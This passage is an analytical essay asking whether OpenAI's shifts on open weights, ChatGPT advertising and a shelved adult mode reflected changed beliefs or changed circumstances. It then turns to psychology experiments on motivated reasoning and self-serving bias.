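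In March 2025 Altman discussed the decision with the business writer Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said that GPT-2 was probably safe but that OpenAI had not known this at the time. He regretted some of the language, which people had taken for hype, but defended the intentions. The company's conduct supports him. OpenAI had no language product to protect, and it dropped the policy when the stated reason for it became weaker. But the decision also brought the company a great deal of publicity a month before it announced its for-profit arm.

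OpenAI's incentives changed with GPT-3. It published a detailed paper in 2020 but kept the weights private and sold access through an API, an interface that lets developers send text to the model over the internet. It openly gave revenue as one reason, along with the cost of running the model and the ability to cut off people who misused it. These reasons were not pretexts, but selling access made OpenAI unlikely to release the weights later, as it had with GPT-2, because that would have meant giving away the product.

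Microsoft soon had an interest in secrecy as well. A filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026), describes an unannounced Microsoft investment of $2 billion in March 2021. Microsoft's earlier license had covered a single OpenAI model, but the new agreement let it commercialize any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI. That right would be worth much less if anyone could download the models for free.

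### Openness as a weapon

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI's leaders considered opening up again, for reasons they did not share with the public. The startup Stability AI had become prominent by giving away Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. On October 1 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced the email after it came out in the lawsuit, Altman wanted to act before Stability did. By Willison's account, he also expected the release to discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

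Sutskever was, if anything, more aggressive. In a text message from that year quoted by Heath, he worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a sideshow and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, replied that OpenAI should bring its technology to as many people as possible, which would help it keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks because of a rumor about Stability, writing that this was "not in line at all with my motivations".

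The release did not happen. These messages are the best evidence that OpenAI's leaders judged openness partly by whether it hurt their rivals, and none of the published passages mentions danger. The messages do not show that the leaders thought the danger was imaginary. GPT-3 was more than two years old in 2022, and someone could consistently believe that publishing it was harmless and that publishing AGI would be far too dangerous. Still, the messages should lower confidence that safety alone determined what OpenAI published.

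### Sutskever's interview

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page report that left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. The report attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. A day later The Verge published Vincent's interview with Sutskever, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*.

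Sutskever first cited competition, saying that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but that this would change as models became more capable, because at some point it would be quite easy to do great harm with them.

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said that anyone who believed AGI would be extremely powerful should see that open-sourcing it was a bad idea. He expected this to be "completely obvious to everyone" within a few years.

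The apology doesn't match the ranking of reasons. He admitted to a mistake about publishing some future AGI, but GPT-4's details were secret mainly because other companies could use them. Someone who remembered only the apology would conclude that the danger of AI had driven the change, although the whole interview suggests that competition had driven it so far and that danger would matter more later.

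Ranking competition above safety counts against the view that safety was a pretext. A speaker using safety as cover for commercial secrecy has little reason to tell a journalist that competition matters more. Suppose one in ten such speakers would say so, compared with half of those giving an honest account. The remark would then multiply the odds that the account is honest by five. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make the remark evidence of a cover-up.

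According to The Decoder, Musk's 2024 lawsuit alleged that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret for commercial reasons and not for safety. Sutskever had publicly conceded most of this a year earlier, so the accusation revealed little. The remaining dispute is over whether safety played any part. OpenAI would probably have kept the design secret even if the model had been harmless, so its concern for safety may have been like the restaurant owner's concern for her staff, sincere but not decisive.

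(Musk had himself answered "Yup" in 2016. When OpenAI's lawyer raised this at the 2026 trial, he also asked whether Musk's own AI company, xAI, had open-sourced its advanced models. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* records the reply: "No, but it will.")

The safety reason is weakest for withholding training data. A list of the texts used to train a model would be useful to a rival, but a person who wants to misuse the model needs the model itself. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, told Vincent that secrecy about the data was itself a safety problem, because users could not tell where the model was likely to fail. He compared the model to a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow.

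Copyright may have been an unstated reason. Artists were already suing companies that had trained image models on their work. When Sutskever was asked whether this was why OpenAI hid its data, he said that training data is technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data was free of pirated material. A company facing possible lawsuits would avoid that question whatever its main reason for secrecy, so his silence is weak evidence of a pretext.

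He did grant "merit" to the argument that more people studying the models would lead to better safeguards, and he said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this reason. Someone giving a purely defensive answer would not have conceded this much.

### Belief change or disclosure

The 2016 email makes "we were wrong" hard to take literally. Sutskever already believed then that openness stops making sense as AI becomes very powerful. He presented this belief as a correction in 2023, but he does not seem to have changed his mind on that point.

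He may have changed his mind about timing. In 2016 he thought full sharing was right for the short and perhaps the medium term, and by 2023 he evidently thought that period was over. If the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had convinced him that AGI was closer than he had expected, he was updating on good evidence. But a plan to share less as AGI approached would have led to the same policy even if AGI was arriving on schedule, and then the explanation would be that his circumstances had changed.

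Other people in the "we" may have changed their minds more. Some researchers had presumably joined because they believed in open science, and Musk had publicly defended wide access three weeks before he agreed with Sutskever's email. The interview doesn't show how many of them had changed their minds. In it, Sutskever describes as an error something that at least two founders had planned. People accept an apology for an honest mistake more easily than an admission that openness had been temporary and good for hiring, although Sutskever may simply have been giving a short answer to a long question.

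OpenAI made the disclosure a year later, in self-defense. OpenAI (2024) quoted the 2016 email to show that Musk had known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. In the main text, the quotation ends in an ellipsis just before the words about recruitment, the part that helped OpenAI's critics most. OpenAI also posted copies of the emails, so it was not hiding the clause, and VentureBeat quoted the sentence in full.

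The email was therefore mainly a disclosure, and only a partial one, because OpenAI had already said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less. In 2024 people learned how early the plan had existed and that recruitment had been a reason for postponing it. The recruitment motive supports a complaint made in 2023 by the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, which accepted that a company may choose profit over cooperation but objected that OpenAI had won its supporters by promising to be different. Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, soon tried to use openness to recruit from OpenAI. Mollman reported that he publicly offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI.

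### The return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with open weights that reasoned through problems nearly as well as OpenAI's best. On January 31 a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would release weights of its own. In the answer preserved by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared this view and that it was not the company's highest priority.

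Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had predicted that everyone would soon agree with the opposite view. He had since left OpenAI, so part of the reversal may reflect a change in staff rather than changes of mind. But Altman had proposed an open model in 2022, while Sutskever was still there, and by his account some colleagues still disagreed with him in 2025.

The market had changed. Altman said in the same Reddit session that OpenAI would keep producing better models but with a smaller lead than before, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Industry figures interviewed in Goldman's *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (2025) said that OpenAI's closed models could not serve some customers, such as banks that wanted to keep data on their own computers and manufacturers whose machines had no internet connection. Naveen Rao of the software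 company Databricks argued that value was moving from the models to the systems that businesses built around them.

Altman was thinking along similar lines. He told Thompson in March 2025 that most models short of the very best would quickly become commodities, and that in five years a website with a billion daily users would be worth more than the most advanced model. For a company with that outlook, giving away a model somewhat behind the frontier costs little. When Thompson suggested that the answer to people building on DeepSeek's free models was for OpenAI to make its own models free, Altman agreed. (OpenAI also presented the move as a way for American AI to prevail over China's.)

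New evidence about danger is harder to identify. Altman conceded to Thompson that OpenAI had been "too conservative in the past", but he expected there could still be big risks and cited no study or incident that had changed his estimate. Capable open models had circulated for two years without an obvious catastrophe, which would count as some evidence. But his main argument was that AI was going to spread everywhere, so it hardly mattered whether OpenAI's model or somebody else's did something bad.

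This is an argument from changed circumstances. If DeepSeek's weights are already available, a similar model from OpenAI adds less danger than it would have on its own, even if nobody has changed their mind about how harmful such models are. The argument is reasonable, but it also applied to older models in 2023, when one of Meta's language models had already leaked online, and OpenAI did not release a GPT-3-level model then. OpenAI seems to have acted on the argument only once its lead had shrunk.

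OpenAI produced its own safety evidence before it published the two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Altman postponed the release in July for further tests, noting that nobody can recall weights once they are out. OpenAI's researchers also trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and reported that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. These tests were a serious attempt to find out whether the release was safe, and they could have stopped it. But they cannot explain why OpenAI wanted an open model, because Altman had already announced one on March 31.

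The company kept its most capable models closed. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued for a balance in which open models spread useful tools and closed ones prevent misuse. Rao called this "talking out of both sides". The position is consistent if only the most capable models are dangerous enough to withhold. But those are also the models customers pay for, and as Goldman pointed out, OpenAI could not afford to release an open model that competed with its own products.

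Other companies also chose what to release in ways that suited their business. Google sold access to its Gemini models and gave away a smaller family called Gemma. Meta, then the leading Western advocate of open models, excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users from its license, which kept its largest rivals from building on its work. Altman mocked this restriction as silly and said OpenAI would not impose one like it.

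### How well the charge of pretext holds up

The best case for OpenAI's sincerity starts with the fact that Sutskever made the safety argument in private when the company had nothing to sell. OpenAI repeated the argument in its charter a year before it took outside investment. It held back GPT-2 for the same reason and released it when the misuse it feared did not appear. Murati objected in private to a rushed release, and Altman admitted in public that his colleagues disagreed with him. People coordinating a cover story would probably not leave such a record.

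Sutskever's fear of misuse has also become more plausible. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged for the first time that one of its models, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools, Astra can find and exploit new security flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. If a lab published such a model's weights, it could not stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

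The case against OpenAI's sincerity depends on how often its policy matched its needs. It was open when it had to recruit researchers it could not afford, closed once it had a product and a lead, and partly open again when the lead shrank. The return to openness is the hardest to explain by concern about danger alone, because models were becoming more capable at the time. Altman's argument about DeepSeek provides an explanation, but his 2022 email shows that he had already wanted an open model to hinder rivals.

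The company's other conduct also weakens the safety explanation. In testimony quoted by Heath, the former board member Tasha McCauley agreed that one reason for removing Altman in 2023 was his failure to tell the board about a test release of GPT-4 in India. The release had gone ahead without review by the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. A company can be careless about one risk and sincerely worried about another, but leaders who kept a model's design secret mainly for safety reasons would have had strong reasons to follow their own review process.

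No one has proven that OpenAI's safety reasons were a pretext in the strict sense. Proof would require a message in which someone who gave safety as a reason admitted that it had played no part, and none has emerged from Musk's lawsuit, although his lawyers had a strong incentive to find one. There is good evidence for a weaker charge, that OpenAI's leaders had several reasons at each stage but until 2023 told the public mainly about the protective ones. Sutskever departed from this pattern in his interview by putting competition first.

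His prediction has held up less well than his reasoning. More than three years later, it is not obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is unwise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it, and that a major American lab returned to open weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, models with abilities like Astra's could be free to download early in 2027.

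## Changed beliefs or changed circumstances in ChatGPT advertising and adult content

Changed circumstances are easiest to recognize when the old position came with a condition, as Altman's best-known remark about advertising did. At Harvard's Memorial Church in May 2024, he said that he hated ads, found mixing them with AI "uniquely unsettling", and saw them as a "last resort". OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026.

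Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) quotes the remark at length but dates it to October 2024, although Josephy and Ravi (2024) had already covered the event for the Harvard Crimson at the start of May. Altman objected that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. He preferred that rich people pay for access so that everyone else could use ChatGPT for free.

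Suppose a man says he would sell his grandfather's piano only as a last resort. If he loses his job and sells it to pay the rent, he has kept his word and may love the piano as much as ever. If he sells it to help pay for a sailing boat, he needs the money only because he chose to buy the boat. If he sells it because he now prefers the empty space, he has changed his mind and isn't selling it as a last resort.

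### How Altman's position softened

Altman never promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT. He said he "wouldn't say never" to ads while Google's chatbot was still called Bard, so no later than February 2024. According to B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*, he thought they might be a plausible solution for people who had no other way to get access. OpenAI gave much the same reason in 2026, which counts in its favor because Altman had mentioned it about two years or more before the decision.

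Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* reports that in 2024 Altman liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew advertisers had not influenced its answers. In March 2025 he still didn't like ads much. He preferred to charge a fee of about 2 percent when someone bought a product they had found through ChatGPT's research tool, without letting sellers pay for better placement. He ranked several other ways of making money above ads but declined to rule anything out.

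By the middle of the year he was "not totally against" ads and praised the ones on Instagram. In October he told Thompson, the Stratechery writer, that there was probably some ad product that would be "a net win to the user", though he did not yet know what it was. An internal OpenAI document had already forecast $1 billion of income in 2026 from "free user monetization", a phrase that could cover purchase fees as well as ads.

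In May 2025 OpenAI also announced that Fidji Simo, who knew the advertising business, would run its applications, including ChatGPT. She was then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had earlier run Facebook's app, and both companies sell advertising. Her appointment may have helped change opinion about advertising inside OpenAI, or OpenAI may have chosen her partly because opinion had already changed.

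Altman gave thin evidence for his change of mind. He told Thompson that Instagram ads had shown him things he would never have found otherwise, and that he had bought a lot of those things. But Instagram had carried ads since 2013, so they were not new evidence in 2025. They also had little to do with what he had said at Harvard, because people don't go to Instagram for impartial advice. Google Search is a closer comparison, since people ask it questions and ads appear beside the answers, but it gave him reason for caution as well as encouragement. He said on OpenAI's podcast that Search had been amazing for a long time, even with lots of ads, but that it now seemed to him to have degraded.

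### The launch and the money

On December 2, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. heise online's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue* reported that he postponed side projects such as advertising. On January 16, 2026, Simo announced that ads were coming.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles. Advertising would support OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible. Ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell users' data to them. Users could turn off personalization and would always have some way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid tier. OpenAI would put trust ahead of revenue and would not optimize for the time people spent in ChatGPT.

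The US test began on February 9 for logged-in adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go subscription. Over the spring OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in May it opened Ads Manager, which lets businesses buy ads without going through a salesperson. Ads had also started in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11, according to updates to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Rijo (2026) counted 63 countries open to advertisers by September 24 in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*.

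OpenAI reports its ad income as an annualized run rate, which is recent income scaled up to a full year. The rate was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and reached $1 billion at the end of August. In early December the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautioned that the last figure might reflect a seasonal peak.

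If ad revenue changes linearly between these figures and stays at the Cyber Monday rate through December, it would total roughly $0.9 billion for 2026. That is close to the old internal target but far below the $2.5 billion that OpenAI forecast in April, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. It would be less than 3 percent of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects this year from all its products.

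### Whether ads were a last resort

A last resort is ordinarily what someone turns to after the alternatives have failed, but OpenAI's main alternative, charging people and businesses, was working. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave the company's annualized revenue as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. When Simo announced the ads, she described the subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong". The December postponement also fits poorly with desperation, although OpenAI could not have sold ads if ChatGPT had lost its users to Google.

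But OpenAI's costs had grown too. heise online reported losses in the billions. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the estimated cost of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at more than $9 billion. Altman said OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for data centers. Only about 5 percent of users had paid accounts, and they brought in about 70 percent of revenue, according to an insider cited by the Financial Times and then by Tom's Guide in *People want to use a lot of AI*.

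These numbers gave OpenAI good reason to look for more income, but the low share of paying users was already known. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* traces the 5 percent figure to estimates from early 2025, around the time Altman was saying that other sources of income ranked higher than ads. The larger change was in how much OpenAI planned to spend, which was its own decision.

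A defender could answer that OpenAI needed the data centers, given what its leaders had believed about computing power since 2017. That fairly explains why OpenAI wanted the money. But it also makes the Harvard condition very easy to meet, because a company whose plans grow faster than its revenue will always be short of money. Listeners in 2024 could reasonably have expected "last resort" to mean a stricter condition.

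By January 2026 OpenAI's executives no longer described ads as something they had been forced into. Friar wrote that when people are close to a decision, "relevant options have real value". If so, ads would be worth showing even if OpenAI had all the money it needed. Altman had been moving toward this view since he began praising Instagram. The condition he set at Harvard was arguably never met, and OpenAI stopped using it as the standard. Altman had presented his dislike of ads as "a personal bias", so the remark should not be read as formal policy. Still, OpenAI had not directly addressed the discrepancy when Tubefilter wrote about it ten days after the announcement.

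OpenAI's later promises were more consistent with his other claim, that combining ads with AI is unsettling. Simo promised to keep ads out of the answers and not to maximize time spent in the app, and both promises address the worry he expressed in 2024. The company could have let ads influence the answers. PPC Land noted reports from December 2025 that its models might prioritize sponsored content in their responses. OpenAI's leaders seem to have still believed that ads could corrupt a chatbot, but decided that they could control the risk.

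### Free access as the reason

OpenAI's main public reason for the ads was access. Altman wrote that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quotes Friar as saying at the World Economic Forum in Davos that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Altman was talking about people who prefer not to pay, while Friar was talking about people who can't. The moral case for ads is stronger for people who can't afford a subscription, but ads on a free tier reach both groups.

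Putting ads on the free tier is weak evidence that OpenAI adopted them to support access. The free tier is the most obvious place for ads if that was the reason, but a company interested only in revenue would put them there too, because free users otherwise bring in nothing and many might upgrade to escape the ads.

The Go tier is more informative, since its subscribers do pay. OpenAI can argue that ads keep the price low, but it launched Go in August 2025 and expanded it to 171 countries before showing any ads. If OpenAI were concerned only with people who will not pay, it would have kept ads out of Go. The decision makes more sense if it also wanted income from customers who pay too little to cover what they use, or wanted to give them a reason to upgrade to Plus. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the ads as part of a broader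 effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing.

If ad money pays for access, free users should get more messages or better models as ad income rises. OpenAI said in January that ads would let people use its tools "with fewer usage limits". In February it let free users turn ads off if they accepted fewer daily messages, which fits the idea that ads pay for the extra ones. But OpenAI gave no numbers. To test this, someone would have to compare the allowance for people who refuse ads with what all free users had before February. If it is smaller, free users must now see ads to get some of the access they already had without them.

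The order in which ads reached different countries is weaker evidence. OpenAI started in the United States and other rich English-speaking countries, and self-service sales reached India, the Middle East and North Africa only at the end of August. People who can't pay are more common in the later markets. But advertisers pay more to reach Americans, so a company trying to subsidize poor users would also start there.

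Ads could not have paid for much of the free tier in their first months. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported $1 billion in annualized ad revenue and more than a billion weekly users, which comes to less than a dollar per user per year. Subscribers, business customers and investors were still covering most of the cost, as they had since ChatGPT launched in 2022. OpenAI has not said that it reserves ad income for free users, and Friar wrote in January that revenue funds "the next wave of compute and innovation". Expanding access is probably a sincere reason for wanting more money for the free tier, but it does not explain why OpenAI also put ads in a paid one.

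### Which promises outsiders can check

OpenAI's promises about ads differ a great deal in how easily anyone outside the company can test them.

| Promise | What it would take to check |
|---|---|
| Ads carry labels and stay apart from answers | Looking at the screen |
| At least one paid tier has no ads | Reading the price list |
| Ads do not influence answers | A large experiment, repeated over time |
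| Advertisers never see conversations | An audit, a leak or a lawsuit |
| OpenAI does not optimize for time spent | Internal targets and product tests |

To test whether ads influence answers, a researcher could ask ChatGPT thousands of shopping questions before and after particular companies start advertising, and count how often it recommends them. Comparing accounts that have ads with accounts that don't would be easier but less reliable, because if OpenAI trained the underlying model to favor advertisers, both would get the same biased answers. OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures, and users may trust answers even when they are biased.

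The promise of an ad-free tier is easy to check but narrow, because it requires only one such tier, at any price. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* pointed out that OpenAI could still put ads on other paid plans.

OpenAI has also changed how it selects and measures ads, without formally breaking any of its principles. In January it planned to choose ads "based on your current conversation". By February it was also using past chats and past interactions with ads. Tubefilter reported in January that OpenAI would not track purchases and would give advertisers only general figures such as views and clicks. By August OpenAI was promoting a tracking pixel, which is code that reports what visitors do on an advertiser's website. It also offered custom audiences, which usually let advertisers target lists of people they already know.

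In October, Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI uses a language model to work out from several messages what a user wants, and runs auctions to place the ads. In February, OpenAI had said that when several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first.

The privacy promise limits what advertisers can learn from OpenAI much more than what OpenAI itself can learn and use. These changes don't prove bad faith, since OpenAI had presented January as only a start. But they fit the kind of pressure Altman described at Harvard, because a company paid by advertisers gains from knowing more about its users whether or not this helps the users.

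### The adult mode that never launched

In August 2025 Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram that OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal. He was proud of how little these distracted the company, citing its decision not to put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, but added that "sometimes we do get tempted". Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults from December. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, set the two statements side by side.

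Someone could consistently oppose an avatar designed to seduce users and still allow a chatbot to write an explicit story when an adult asks for one, because the two are different products. But Altman also said that the December version would act more like a friend, and in a very "human-like" way, for users who wanted it. That brought the plan closer to the kind of avatar he had been proud of avoiding.

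Altman justified allowing adult content by appealing to freedom. He said OpenAI would "treat adult users like adults" and compared its safeguards to the age limits on R-rated films. He called this freedom an important part of OpenAI's mission, although in August he had praised the company for resisting a sexual product because of its long-term goal. Since that goal is broad enough to support both positions, it can't explain why he moved from one to the other.

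The announcement did contain a factual claim, that OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out. The investor Mark Cuban immediately doubted this. OpenAI planned to estimate each user's age with AI instead of checking identity documents, and its own tests went badly. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gave an error rate of about 10 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that would have let in about 12 million.

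OpenAI's engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual material. When they added such material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The company's advisory council on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, warning of unhealthy emotional attachment, and one member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Plaintiffs in at least eight lawsuits were already alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

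OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again in early March. Android Authority reported that the company attributed the March delay to higher priorities. But according to the Financial Times, as summarized by Business Today (2026), people inside OpenAI had been debating whether to scrap the feature entirely. Both accounts can be true, but the public explanation left out the internal debate, which was more important.

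Later that month OpenAI put adult mode on hold with no new date. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. Some employees had questioned what the feature had to do with the company's mission, and some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

In August 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that OpenAI would try to enroll all young users automatically in a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Better ways of separating teenagers from adults could eventually make adult mode easier to launch. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still considering adult mode but had set no launch date, and that the old restrictions remained in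 force.

### Why the retreat says little about principle

OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode is weak evidence that it put principle ahead of profit, even when contrasted with its decision to run ads. Dropping a product is evidence of principle only to the extent that an unprincipled company would have kept it, and by March 2026 an unprincipled company had plenty of reasons to stop. The age checks didn't work, the models produced material that could get OpenAI into legal trouble, and investors expected little profit. Suppose a lab guided by principle would have shelved the product 95 percent of the time, and one guided only by profit 80 percent. Seeing it shelved would then multiply the odds that OpenAI was guided by principle by only about 1.2.

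That same week OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned. A planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed as a result. Investors wanted the company to concentrate on tools for businesses. OpenAI might well have dropped adult mode at the same time even if nobody had raised a moral objection.

The order of events is a little more revealing, because OpenAI kept working on the plan after the advisory council had unanimously opposed it. The council's objection was therefore not enough to stop the plan, but it is harder to say whether it was necessary. Staff and advisers may have persuaded some executives while the investors persuaded others, and the reports don't show what Altman came to believe. He may have concluded that he had been wrong about age checks, which would be updating, or he may still have thought adult mode was a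 good idea but decided it was not worth the conflict.

In his August remark, Altman took credit for resisting something that would have brought in growth or revenue. If the investors were right that the upside was small, OpenAI gave up less by resisting than he implied.

Unlike adult content, ads were already earning money in March. OpenAI also relied on age prediction for ads, since it had promised not to show them to users it predicted were under 18, but errors there did much less harm. A company that cared about children could reasonably accept the risk of mistakenly showing a teenager an ad for hot sauce, but not adult content. Keeping the ads also doesn't prove that OpenAI lacks principles, since a company that sincerely believed ads paid for free access would have kept them too.

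The same caution applies to OpenAI's competitors. In January 2026, Tom's Guide noted that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had no ads. But Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses, and Gemini was a small part of Google, which had large revenues elsewhere. Neither company had to support hundreds of millions of free users without another way to pay for them, so staying ad-free cost them less than it would have cost OpenAI.

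OpenAI said it was holding back adult mode while it waited for research on how explicit chats affect people. Its later decisions could help show whether that was the real reason. If it publishes the research and keeps adult mode off because of the findings, even after the age checks work and investors want the product, the decision will be hard to explain by profit alone. If it launches adult mode without the research once the business case improves, the missing research was probably not the reason for the delay.

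## Motivated reasoning in individuals, the experiments and their limits

Altman grew more favorable to advertising as OpenAI's spending plans grew, and he may have been sincere throughout. How much suspicion that pattern deserves depends on how much self-interest can change what a person honestly believes. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure this by giving people a reason to want a conclusion and then asking them what they think is true, often paying them for accurate answers.

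### Kunda's account

The standard explanation comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people are not free to believe whatever they like. Someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accepts the conclusion only if the case seems good enough. The wish affects which memories come to mind, which rules of inference seem to apply, and which evidence the person examines closely. Because the person has reasoned, the result feels objective. People don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind and perhaps supported the opposite conclusion.

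Suppose a woman wants to buy an old house, and a surveyor reports damp under the roof. If she tells her husband that the roof is sound, knowing that it leaks, she is lying. If she just feels sure that it will be fine, that is wishful thinking. If she looks for reasons to believe it will be fine, she is engaging in motivated reasoning. She might remember friends whose damp roofs lasted for decades, and ask for a second opinion on the roof but not on the wiring, which the surveyor praised. She is deceiving herself, in the strict sense, if at some level she already knows about the leak and stays out of the attic to avoid admitting it. Motivated reasoning doesn't require this hidden knowledge, since she may have stopped looking before she learned the truth.

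Kunda drew on experiments in which beliefs moved only part of the way toward the desired conclusion. In a 1959 study by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people who had agreed to describe a boring task as exciting later rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while a comparison group rated it −0.45. Their opinion improved, but it stayed far below what they had said aloud. In another study, researchers told some students that introversion leads to academic success and others that extraversion does. Students in the first group recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. But the extraverts among them still saw themselves as more extraverted than the introverts did.

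Part of this foundation has since weakened. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported an attempt by 39 laboratories, with nearly 4,900 participants, to repeat a standard experiment of the 1959 kind. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved toward the essay's position, but they moved about as much when researchers told them to write it as when they seemed to have a choice. Kunda had treated free choice as essential, because people who choose to defend a bad position have a motive to decide that it isn't so bad. If choice makes no difference, the change may come from rehearsing the arguments and have little to do with that motive.

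### Looking longer at bad news

Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop looking for evidence, in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told volunteers they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put saliva on a test strip and waited. Some had heard that the strip would change color if they were healthy, and others that it would change if they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Volunteers for whom this was bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test.

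In a companion experiment, volunteers judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of unflattering information about him, one at a time. Those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, according to Decision Science News, while those who liked him kept going in search of something good. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich has described the difference as asking "Can I believe this?" about welcome claims and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome ones.

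Repeating a test only after unwelcome results can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a test misses an illness one time in ten. Of the ill people who accept their first result, 10 percent will be falsely reassured. If they instead repeat the test up to twice after bad news and stop at the first good result, the figure rises to about 27 percent. A lab that reruns only its discouraging safety trials would make the same mistake without anyone falsifying results.

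### Litigants who read the same file

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran the best-known experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to judge facts or fairness in one's own favor. They used a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One participant played the motorcyclist and another the driver, and both knew they had read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to settle, while simulated legal fees reduced what each could take home.

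In the 1993 version, with 160 students, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $14,527 higher than the defendants', according to *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019). The two sides' ideas of a fair settlement were $17,709 apart. Both gaps are large compared with the award they were trying to guess, which was $30,560. Both sides also remembered more of the arguments that helped them, as Kunda's account predicts. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

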